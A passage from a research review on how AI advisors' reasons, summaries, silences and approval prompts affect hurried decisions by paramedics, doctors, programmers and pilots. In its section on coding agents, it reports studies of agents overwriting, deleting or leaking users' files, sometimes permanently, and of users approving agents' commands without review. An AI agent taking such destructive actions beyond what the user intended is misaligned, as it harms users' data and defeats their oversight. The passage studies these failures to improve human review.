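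When money was the only pressure and wrong answers cost 80 cents, people spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, higher pay had reduced overreliance. The results may differ because extra effort helps people trace a path through a maze but doesn't help them identify a fake review that has no clear signs of being fake.

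### Reasons in hurried medical decisions

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, published in 2023, compared advice with and without an explanation when physicians had to sort patients by urgency quickly. The explanation made no difference to how far physicians moved towards the advice. The researchers had expected a difference, and they suggest that some physicians may have dismissed the advice because they doubted some of the factors in the explanation.

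The explanation may have changed physicians' decisions even though the average stayed the same. Physicians might have rejected more wrong advice and accepted more correct advice, which would have improved their decisions, or done the opposite, which would have made them worse. The researchers discuss a more interactive system, in which the physician and the computer would exchange arguments for their own conclusions and against the other's, but they warn that it would take more time per decision.

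Explanations can also save time. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians worked through ten cases with a decision tool. They saw only the tool's score for the first five cases, and the score with an explanation for the other five. The table gives the median time per case.

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
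| Clinician disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

The faster agreement was statistically significant (p = .04), but the slower disagreement was not (p = .17). The researchers attribute the faster decisions to over-reliance on the explanations. Practice could also have sped up decisions, because the explained cases always came last. Practice would not explain why disagreement took longer, though that difference may be due to chance.

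If the pattern is real, it complicates the idea that each reason adds a fixed amount of reading time. A reason may end the decision sooner if it fits what the user already believes, but start an argument if it conflicts. For the paramedic, the allergy line might save time when the man is wearing an allergy bracelet and add time when he says he takes aspirin every day. The extra seconds could matter in the second case, because the record may be wrong.

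### What researchers have yet to test

More recent experiments under time pressure have mostly studied other questions. Van Rossum (2025), a student thesis with 74 participants, compared advice from an AI and from a human at two levels of accuracy, with and without time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues had military participants play drone operators deciding whether to launch an attack.

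*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) varies the explanation that accompanies an AI's verdict. Participants checked factual claims with the verdict and either an explanation of it, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or no explanation. After five minutes, the evidence and explanations disappeared and participants had to decide. Because everyone had the same five minutes, the experiment can compare the explanations but can't show whether a shorter limit would change their effects.

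No experiment described here has compared a bare recommendation, a one-line reason and a full argument while delay did real harm. None simulated the time pressure a paramedic faces with a blocked artery, where the harm grows with every second. Swaroop and colleagues' timers were closer to the pressure on a pharmacist working through a list of alerts, and the pathologists' countdown and the hotel-review bonus were hard deadlines. A hard deadline is a poor way to measure how much delay people would accept to read a reason, because reading carries no penalty until time runs out.

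Researchers could imitate that by running the three-version trial suggested earlier for designers and paying participants from a sum that shrinks every second. Half of each group would work without the shrinking sum, so researchers could see how well each version works with and without time pressure.

Such an experiment would need many people, because a realistic advisor is seldom wrong. Suppose a one-line reason raises error recovery from 20% to 30% when people have time and does nothing when they are hurried. Researchers would need about 550 wrong recommendations in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. If each participant saw 30 recommendations, three of them wrong, that would take about 1,100 participants, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar. Researchers can recruit that many online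 workers, but practising professionals are much harder to find, and the pathology study had 28.

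## Experiments on shorter, later and optional reasons

In the hotel-review study, neither highlighting nor a short paragraph from ChatGPT protected hurried people from the AI's errors. To help users judge advice, designers can also ask them to decide before they see it, shorten the reasons, hide the reasons behind a button, or have the system stay silent when it is unsure. Most experiments on these methods measure whether a method helps, and sometimes how long it takes, without putting people under time pressure, so we can only infer its value in an emergency.

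### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision instead of accepting the first answer they see. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three as ways to reduce overreliance on AI. In the first, people made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and reasons and could change their minds. In the second, people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image before they saw any advice. In the third, the suggestion and reasons stayed hidden until the user clicked a button.

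The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table compares people who used any of the three forcing designs with people who saw the same advice and reasons immediately.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
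|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people catch errors but did not make them more accurate overall, so they must have been less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the figures, accuracy on those meals was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. In the terms of the earlier rule, r was 0.19 and f was roughly estimated at 0.05, so forcing improves decisions only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time.

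The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that the 30-second wait helps more than the quicker designs, and it would be hard to justify in an ambulance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that users might switch off the features that protect them. With these designs, the share of fully correct answers when the advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

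A 2026 trial with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university tested, in isolation, the effect of deciding before seeing AI advice. All the trainees worked through classroom scenarios. One group recorded a judgement before seeing a generative AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were misleading. Answers counted as correct only if both the teaching plan and the rationale matched the experts' choice.

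When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times as high for trainees who decided before seeing the advice. For example, if 40% of the advice-first group had been right, 56% of the decide-first group would have been. The decide-first group was also much less likely to copy a misleading recommendation in full.

When the recommendations were good, deciding first made no significant difference (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). But the interval does not rule out a real loss. If 80% of the advice-first group had been right, its lower end would mean about 71% for the decide-first group. Half of the recommendations in this trial were misleading, so the gain on those easily outweighed any such loss. With an advisor that is wrong one time in fifty, the loss could outweigh the gain.

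Deciding first also takes time, adding about 14 seconds per case under the timers in Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment. The extra time depends on whether the user would have formed a judgement anyway. The paramedic has probably chosen aspirin before any warning appears. A warning that appears when the paramedic selects the drug is therefore already a decide-first design, and it adds no delay of its own, provided it arrives before the patient swallows the tablet. For an unfamiliar problem, deciding first means solving the problem unaided, which is the work the advisor was supposed to save. The method therefore mainly suits urgent decisions that the user can make quickly alone.

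### Shorter reasons

In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) measured how much time shorter reasons save. Their 44 participants watched 30-second first-person videos and imagined that they were the person filming. After each video, a simulated smartwatch suggested an action, such as opening a running playlist, which they accepted or dismissed. The language model GPT-4 wrote the suggestions and reasons. Some reasons were in prose, and others were four brief labels giving the person's apparent goal and activity, a nearby object and the location.

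Prose added 4.6 seconds to people's response times compared with a bare recommendation, and the labels added 1.9 seconds. People also found the labels less effort to read. They accepted suggestions with labels about seven percentage points more often than suggestions with prose or no reasons.

That rise in acceptance is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted good suggestions more often than bad ones. The labels may have helped people see that a suggestion fitted the situation, or simply made it look well founded. Participants were somewhat less satisfied with the labels than with prose, and some wanted the detail that the labels left out. With "Location: kitchen", users can see what the system noticed but must work out why it matters. The aspirin advisor's one line, "The record lists an allergy to it", is nearly as short and makes the relevance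 clear.

A designer can also shorten a justification by keeping only its gist. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared gist summaries, which give the main point, with verbatim summaries, which keep the specific details. Participants chose between two options by revealing facts about each, one at a time, and could take notes and ask an AI to summarise them. The AI didn't recommend either option, so this is indirect evidence about justifications.

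In the main experiment, 54 people lost three points for each fact they revealed and gained 50 for choosing the better option. Those who could request summaries, whether gist or verbatim, chose correctly an estimated 18 percentage points more often. The two kinds were about equally good overall, but gist summaries did better when important and trivial facts arrived in random order, as they might in a badly kept medical record. Gist summaries also left people more confident in the information.

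But people with summaries revealed about nine more facts than people without them. At three points each, the extra facts lowered their scores by about 28 points, while an 18-point rise in accuracy added about nine. These figures leave out a bonus for identifying the most valuable facts. A summary that saves reading time can thus lead people to spend more time searching. Quan and Chin suggest that the gist helps people stop at the right moment, but their evidence is weak because 44% of people with gist summaries stopped within the best range, compared with 42% of those with verbatim ones.

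A probability is even shorter than a gist. In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment, students given probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors than those given written reasons, although the two groups saw different errors.

### Reasons on request

The button in Buçinca and colleagues' study hid the recommendation along with the reasons. A hurried user would usually want to see the recommendation at once, with only the reasons behind a button. Wang and colleagues included a version like this. The watch showed the four labels automatically when the AI had low confidence in a suggestion, and kept them behind a button when its confidence was high.

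The version with hidden labels added 2.7 seconds to the response time, compared with 1.9 seconds when the labels were always visible. The small difference may be due to chance, but hiding the labels clearly did not save much time. Thirty of the 44 participants complained about the extra effort, though 15 described this version as quick and easy. If a reason takes two seconds to read, deciding whether to open it and tapping the button can take as long. A one-line reason should therefore stay in view, and a button makes sense only for longer text. Even a visible reason can be unwelcome at the wrong moment, and one participant said of driving that "it wouldn't be helpful for me to stop and read that explanation".

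Hiding reasons when the AI is confident also requires a good measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues had three people rate how likely the AI's suggestions were to be right for 27 of the videos. The model's stated confidence had no clear relation to these ratings (correlation of 0.17). A measure that also included how consistently the model answered when asked repeatedly correlated more strongly with them (0.56). A designer who relies on stated confidence could hide the reasons for the wrong recommendations.

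When users must press a button to see reasons, the benefit depends on when they choose to press it. In the interviews for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users mainly wanted explanations when a recommendation seemed irrelevant or unfamiliar. Asking for reasons only when surprised is a sensible way to save time, but users who do this miss errors they share with the system. Skimming carried the same danger in the study by Spillner and colleagues.

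A "Why?" button may also make a recommendation look well supported to users who never press it. Similarly, Spillner and colleagues observe, from their own use of language models, that people often notice that an answer has a source without taking in what the source contains. An experiment could test the button's effect by comparing recommendations with and without it, and counting how many wrong recommendations people accept without pressing it.

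Some designers propose several layers of detail. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a system that would begin with a short summary in plain language. Users could then open the passages that influenced the result and, below those, a ranking of the most influential features. The project has not yet tested whether people make better decisions with these layers. Its first planned trial compares brief written rationales with and without highlighting.

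### Choices that the user never made

A recommendation can be well reasoned and still rest on an assumption that the user would reject. This happens often with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds a price. The teacher checks that the price matches the website, buys the tickets, and has to pay a surcharge at the door. More reasons for the price would have helped only if they had mentioned residency. The aspirin advisor makes a similar assumption when it finds two patients with the same name and picks one of the records.

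Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested whether showing people alternative analyses makes them defer less to an AI. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and gave each two research questions, one of which was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Participants gave an estimate, saw the results of an AI's analysis, and then gave another estimate. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine for the other, each based on different but defensible choices about the data and methods.

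The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result of the nine. The weight people gave to such extreme results, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the result) to 1 (adopting it), was 0.28 lower when they saw alternatives. People rarely thought of alternatives unprompted. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis.

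When people saw the alternatives, they spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing the results and found the task more mentally demanding. Nine analyses may have reduced deference slightly more than three did, but the difference was uncertain. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because an agent will not always produce the most extreme answer. If it produced one near the middle, the alternatives could draw people away from a good estimate.

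An extra 138 seconds is nearly seven times as long as it takes to read the full aspirin argument. A paramedic could not review nine versions of a warning, but might have time for one alternative that would change the decision. For example, the advisor could add "Matched by name only; two patients have this name", and the paramedic could ask for the man's date of birth. To save the paramedic this time, the designer would have to find out in advance which of the system's assumptions most often go wrong.

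In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tried to fit the review into time that users already spend waiting. They built a side panel that appears next to an agent while it works. The panel lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, such as how to interpret an ambiguous request, and ideas the user might want to explore. Clicking an item opens a card with more detail.

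Sixteen employees of a technology company used agents to make either video clips or small web tools, once with the panel and once without it. The median wait was about the same with the panel (72 seconds) as without it (76 seconds). With the panel, participants rated themselves higher on considering alternatives they would not have thought of alone (a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 4), but their ratings of mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working and they could still correct it. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether people deferred less to the agent or ended up with better results.

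According to their records, participants opened 45 of the 112 items of optional detail, or 40%. They may have read others without opening them, because a short description of each was always visible. Busy users would probably open fewer, because these participants were waiting for the agent anyway, the panel was new to them, and researchers were watching.

Reviewing an agent's choices during a wait takes no extra time only if the user would otherwise be idle. Four participants said they sometimes ran several agents at once, so they might have spent the same minute checking another one. A paramedic has some idle waits, such as riding to a call as a passenger, but the advisor cannot explain a warning about a patient it has not yet identified. Once the crew reaches the patient, they need any spare seconds for treatment.

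### Staying silent

A system can also withhold advice when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. This could suit a hospital pharmacist with a long list of alerts, because each withheld alert leaves more time for the others. But people might react badly to a system that sometimes gives no advice.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied these reactions with 455 online participants, who made eight personal finance decisions. For each one, they chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. About half the participants received advice on every decision. The others learned at the start that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and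 the table shows how often people switched to the AI's option on those two.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The silences made self-rated experts more willing to accept later advice than experts who always received it, though not much more willing than they had been at the start. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts who always received advice went from accepting 57% of it to 41%, while those who experienced silences went from 61% to 67%. Constant advice seems to have made the experts less willing to accept it, even though all of it was sound. Among everyone else, the silences were followed by a small drop in acceptance, which could be chance.

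Experts also reported less mental burden when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6), and Wolczynski and colleagues propose this as the reason acceptance rose. In their own model, however, the lower burden accounts for only about two percentage points of the increase. Irritation could be another cause, because on two decisions the AI that always advised recommended a different but equally good option, whatever the participant had chosen. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements put the experts off, but with only 115 experts they could have missed a modest effect.

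The researchers chose the silences at random, so the experiment tests how people react to silence and cannot show whether silence in doubtful cases prevents errors. A hypothetical example shows how it might. If an advisor is right in 90 of 100 cases and withholds its advice in the ten most doubtful, five of which it would have got wrong, it is right in 85 of the remaining 90, or about 94%. Under the earlier rule, with the same invented values for r, f and the cost of errors, the benefit of a one-line reason before counting time then falls from 2.1 to about 0.7. Withholding advice in the right cases therefore reduces the need to give reasons for the remaining advice.

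The user still has to decide the ten withheld cases, which are likely to be difficult. Withholding a recommendation spares the user from reading a doubtful one but leaves them to solve the problem alone. A pharmacist can set such a case aside and call the doctor who wrote the prescription. The paramedic has to decide about the aspirin now, and may only have time to ask the man whether he has taken it before.

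Showing nothing is also dangerous if users could mistake it for an all-clear. The finance participants saw a message each time the AI withheld its advice, but an allergy checker normally shows nothing when it finds no allergy. If it also showed nothing when it could not tell which record belonged to the patient, the paramedic would not know that the check had failed. The checker could instead show a line such as "Allergies not checked: two matching records", which takes about two seconds to read.

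## Records and interviews from systems in use

Participants in an experiment see a few dozen recommendations and know that researchers are watching. At work, a person may respond to the same system thousands of times, with real files, patients or passengers at risk. Few ambulance crews use an AI advisor yet, but programmers, hospital doctors and airline pilots already work with systems that tell them what to do or ask for their approval. Some of these systems use fixed rules instead of AI, but their users must also choose between acting at once and stopping to check.

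### Agents that ask permission

Programmers now hand many tasks to agents that edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer. A language model writes each command, and a surrounding program runs it and passes the result back to the model, which writes the next one. If a command might do harm, the program can show an approval prompt before running it. The user can usually allow the command once, allow all similar commands in future, or refuse. An approval prompt is in effect a recommendation, because the agent proposes an action and the user decides whether to allow it.

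A single session can include hundreds of commands. If the agent prompted the user on 200 of them and each prompt took five seconds, the user would spend nearly 17 minutes on prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues quote a programmer who told them there is no point using an agent to work faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Users who tire of the prompts may approve everything without reading it, or switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly by overwriting, deleting or leaking them. It found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run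 a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue, because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The harm can be serious, since 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether users had recovered their data involved a permanent loss of some or all of it. But the reports cannot show how much the risk rises when users stop reading. Only 158 of the 290 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe flaws that could cause it. People also rarely post about times when automatic approval went well or a prompt helped them stop a mistake. Failures of the surrounding program's safeguards were a factor in 218 reports and model errors in 168, so user review was not the most common factor.

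Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite a rate of 93% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users may be approving requests without reading them, but if 93% of the requests were sound, a user who read every one and refused only the bad ones would have the same approval rate.

### What programmers read and what they want

To find out how people handle permission prompts, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Because these habits are self-reported, the true level of attention may be lower.

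Agents often display the reasoning behind their actions, but 42% of respondents sometimes skipped this too, or read only part of it, because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work recalled deciding, "I'm not going to read anything".

People were selective about which requests they skipped. Among the respondents, 77% looked more closely at requests to change files, delete them or gain wider permissions on the computer, and 64% at requests they had not expected. Being selective is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it fails when a harmful command looks routine, as the setup script did.

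When Salerno and colleagues asked programmers what should change, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, 56% wanted finer control over what it may do, and 46% wanted to see what it had accessed. Programmers can set limits before the agent starts and read a record after it finishes, so much of what they wanted would not give them more to read while a prompt is waiting.

Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, because their interviewees were cautious about permanent changes. One interviewee relied on backups and would ask "why do you want to delete this?" before agreeing to a deletion. The proposal is untested. Most reasons help the user judge whether the advice is right, but a line such as "This can be restored from yesterday's backup" would help the user judge how large the loss from a mistake would be and so, by the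 earlier rule, how much more reading is worthwhile.

### A command, a warning or a preview

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in use and found approval prompts in 15. Some prompts show only a request to allow the action. Others show the raw command, the command with an explanation of its risk, or a preview of the changes the action would make.

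In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked an agent to replace the word "hello" in one file. The agent's prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result, although its only effect was to change one word. The table shows how much the three designs differ when applied to this request. The risk explanation in it is invented.

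| Design | What the prompt would show | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw command | The script | Work out what the script does |
| Command with risk explained | The script and "This changes a file outside the project folder" | Decide whether that is acceptable, and trust that nothing else matters |
| Preview of changes | The old line and the new line | Compare the change with the request |

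The preview comes closest to giving a reason users can check, because they know what they asked for and can see at a glance whether the change matches it. A risk explanation is also quick to read, but users who cannot follow the script have no way to tell whether the explanation is complete. The survey describes these designs but does not test which leads to better decisions. It also finds that previews mostly accompany file edits, while the more common prompts about single commands usually show the raw text.

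One reason may be that software can easily preview an edit but often cannot predict what a program will do without running it. Zhong and colleagues built a system that runs each command but holds back its changes to files until the user accepts them. The user reviews the combined changes at the end, and the agent can inspect the effects of each command along the way. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed the damage and reversed it themselves. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the user had to spot them.

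This replaces many interruptions with one review, but a tired user may skim a long list of changes as readily as a prompt. The system also still has to ask before some actions, such as those that could leak a password, because a leak can't be undone. Users can also reduce interruptions by setting rules in advance. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a simulation with 113 people in which setting rules led them to block fewer unwanted actions.

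### Alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another, hospital software interrupts with an alert that the doctor can accept or override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a study in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital had overridden 92% of 7,098 such alerts in a year.

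Programmers who tire of an agent's permission prompts habitually approve them, and doctors who tire of alerts habitually override them. Both responses let people carry on with what they were doing. Too many interruptions can therefore lead people to rely too much on an agent that asks permission and too little on alerts that warn against an action. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter.

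However, many overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen the drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides made between 2009 and 2011 by the primary-care clinicians who overrode alerts most often. About 68% were appropriate, and the rest exposed patients to risks such as severe drops in blood pressure.

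Doctors who override an alert may still be acting on it. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as it recommended (27%). In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. These doctors may have been checking the alert, but choosing a reason from a list is also a quick way to dismiss one, and it does not show that the doctor went on to do the check.

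Doctors may also know something that an alert does not take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of taking such drugs before, but only about 4% of the others. The paramedic's patient who takes aspirin every morning is another case where the patient's history conflicts with the alert. Previous use is evidence that a drug is safe for someone, but it does not prove that a new dose will be.

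In the same study, emergency clinicians overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%), while those in family and internal medicine overrode 52%. If time pressure were the main cause of overrides, emergency clinicians would probably have overridden a larger share. But they may have seen more patients with no history of these drugs, or had other painkillers available. Hospital records cover thousands of decisions about real patients, but those patients were not randomly assigned to departments, so a difference between departments could have many causes.

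The same problem makes it hard to say whether stated reasons affect overrides. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, many clinicians found the alerts hard to read. One complained of "far too much text", and many felt that the alerts did not clearly explain how the drugs interacted or how serious the result would be. An alert can evidently be too long and still leave out the reason a doctor wants. Some clinicians also disagreed with the stated reasons. These are opinions, though, and the override rates above come from alerts as hospitals had installed them. To measure the effect of reasons, a hospital would have to show some doctors an alert with a reason and others the same alert without one.

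The evidence for showing fewer alerts is more direct. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged insignificant. Even at three seconds each, the insignificant alerts would have taken doctors more than two minutes per admission to read. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to show 75% fewer alerts, which saved more time than better wording would have. Doctors accepted the redesigned system more readily.

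### Junior and senior clinicians

Unlike brief alerts, some newer systems let clinicians explore the evidence. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied an assistant already installed in the participating hospitals. It charts how a patient's risk has changed, lists the test results that most influence its prediction, and adds a written recommendation from a language model. Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees each assessed ten past cases, five with the assistant and five with an ordinary display of the same records. Most judged whether a patient with kidney failure was likely to die within a year, and the others judged the risk of premature birth.

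The researchers had usable screen recordings for nine senior clinicians and three junior ones (five years' experience or less). The accuracy figures cover only the eight participants from one hospital. None of the changes in the table was statistically significant.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case, seniors | 114 | 132 |
| Seconds per case, juniors | 111 | 75 |
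| Accuracy, seniors | 56% | 80% |
| Accuracy, juniors | 73% | 60% |

In the recordings, seniors inspected points on the risk chart about three and a half times as often as juniors and compared past and present results about four times as often, which may explain why they took longer. Both differences were statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that juniors used the assistant to structure their analysis, while seniors tested its logic against their own.

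If the pattern is real, the same reasons can speed up one user and slow down another, and the drop in juniors' accuracy is worrying, especially as their average confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5. But a few cases could easily account for all of these changes. The ordinary display also lacked the assistant's predictions, so the study cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the advice.

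The interviews give clearer examples of how the assistant's reasons affected doctors. One doctor, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, said that the assistant's emphasis on other results had "opened up my thinking". Another noticed that it had cited a digestive disease as a risk factor when the record showed that the patient did not have one. She could catch the error because the assistant had stated its reason, which she could check against the record. However, no patient was waiting for any of these decisions, and doctors on a busy ward might have less time for such checks.

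### Stress in the ambulance

Ambulance clinicians have less time to explore. Hou and colleagues also asked their 25 interviewees how stress affects their thinking, and nine said that in a crisis they fall back on their training. One described "tunnel vision", in which a clinician focuses on the urgent task and misses other information. Hou and colleagues connect this with an earlier simulation in which stressed paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. A paramedic in that state may correctly follow the instruction "Do not give aspirin" but take in little of the justification after it.

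The crews also had reason to doubt the information an advisor would use. Nineteen said details become distorted between the caller, the dispatcher and the ambulance. One had been sent to patients reported to have abdominal pain and found them in full cardiac arrest. An advisor that relied on the dispatcher's notes would repeat such errors and might make them sound convincing. Naming the source could help, because a paramedic who reads "according to the caller" knows to check.

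The AI's reasons mattered to these clinicians for more than catching mistakes. Eleven feared losing control over their own decisions, and nine worried about who would be responsible for AI errors. One said that if the AI is wrong, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it". Hou and colleagues therefore recommend that an AI give its clinical reasons and let the clinician overrule it. They also suggest that it limit itself to collecting data during the most serious emergencies, offer optional help in less serious ones, and make active suggestions when there is little urgency.

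The second proposal limits the first. In a cardiac arrest, where a wrong decision could be fatal, the system would give neither recommendations nor reasons. That may be right if any prompt would distract the crew, but it can't be determined from the interviews, because the clinicians were mostly imagining AI systems and people often behave differently when they use a real one.

### Orders in the cockpit

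Airline pilots regularly train to follow the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives almost no reasons for its instructions. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each could come dangerously close. First, a recorded voice says "Traffic, traffic", and a display marks the other aircraft. If the danger grows, the voice says "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs while the other descends.

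The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects pilots to start a collision-avoidance manoeuvre within five seconds of the system's order, or within two and a half if the system later strengthens or reverses it. A pilot could read a short reason in five seconds but could seldom check it. The other aircraft may be hidden in cloud, and any aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the alarm. The order also depends on what the other aircraft's system has told its pilot to do.

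Testing and training replace reasons given on the spot. Before regulators approved the system, engineers simulated very large numbers of encounters to estimate how much it would reduce the risk of collision, including cases where following it would make matters worse. The FAA's training guidance covers how the system works, its limits and when a pilot may disregard an order. Pilots also practise the response in a simulator and repeat the training periodically. They therefore learn why they should obey before they take off, and in the air they need only recognise the order and carry it out.

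The first call also gives the crew some evidence in advance. They learn that an aircraft is near and where to look, so the order to climb or descend is less of a surprise. The FAA tells pilots not to manoeuvre based on this call alone.

Training has to establish which instruction users should follow when two conflict. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb, but they continued to descend. The crew of a cargo jet were also descending, as their own TCAS had ordered, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board both. One line saying that the other aircraft was descending might have changed the Russian crew's decision. Regulators instead removed the need to decide by making it clear that pilots should follow TCAS when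 a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

Even a bare order can be confusing. An earlier version of TCAS used "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Investigators found that some pilots had done the opposite, and the next version used "Level off, level off", which made the required action clear without adding any reasons.

TCAS shows that professionals can act on bare recommendations when lives are at stake. It does not show that they do better without reasons, because every crew receives the same kind of order and there is no comparison group. Bare recommendations also suit its task unusually well. The system calculates the other aircraft's distance from the timing of its radio replies, which also report its height, and the pilot seldom knows anything about the danger that the system does not. The aspirin advisor, by contrast, depends on a record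 that may belong to someone else, and the paramedic can check it by asking the patient.

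## What regulators and AI developers ask for

Regulators approved TCAS only after extensive testing, so pilots can obey it without an explanation. Under US law, medical software that lets a professional review the basis of its recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device, but the FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot. The European Union has a law on overseeing AI, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots publish rules on how their models should answer.

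### Software that escapes device regulation

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. Congress exempted some software for health professionals in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
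2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision by offering recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 on how it interprets them is not binding. A maker can therefore try to meet the criteria in another way, though the FDA may disagree and treat the product as an unauthorised device.

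The aspirin advisor looks like a good candidate for the exemption, because the FDA includes drug-allergy notifications in its examples of exempt software. But those notifications qualify only if the professional can review the basis for the warning. An advisor that read the man's heart tracing as well as his medical record would not qualify, however well it explained its advice. A blunt command could also be a problem, because the agency says exempt software should not give "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". But where only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives such an output, if it meets the other criteria.

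### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

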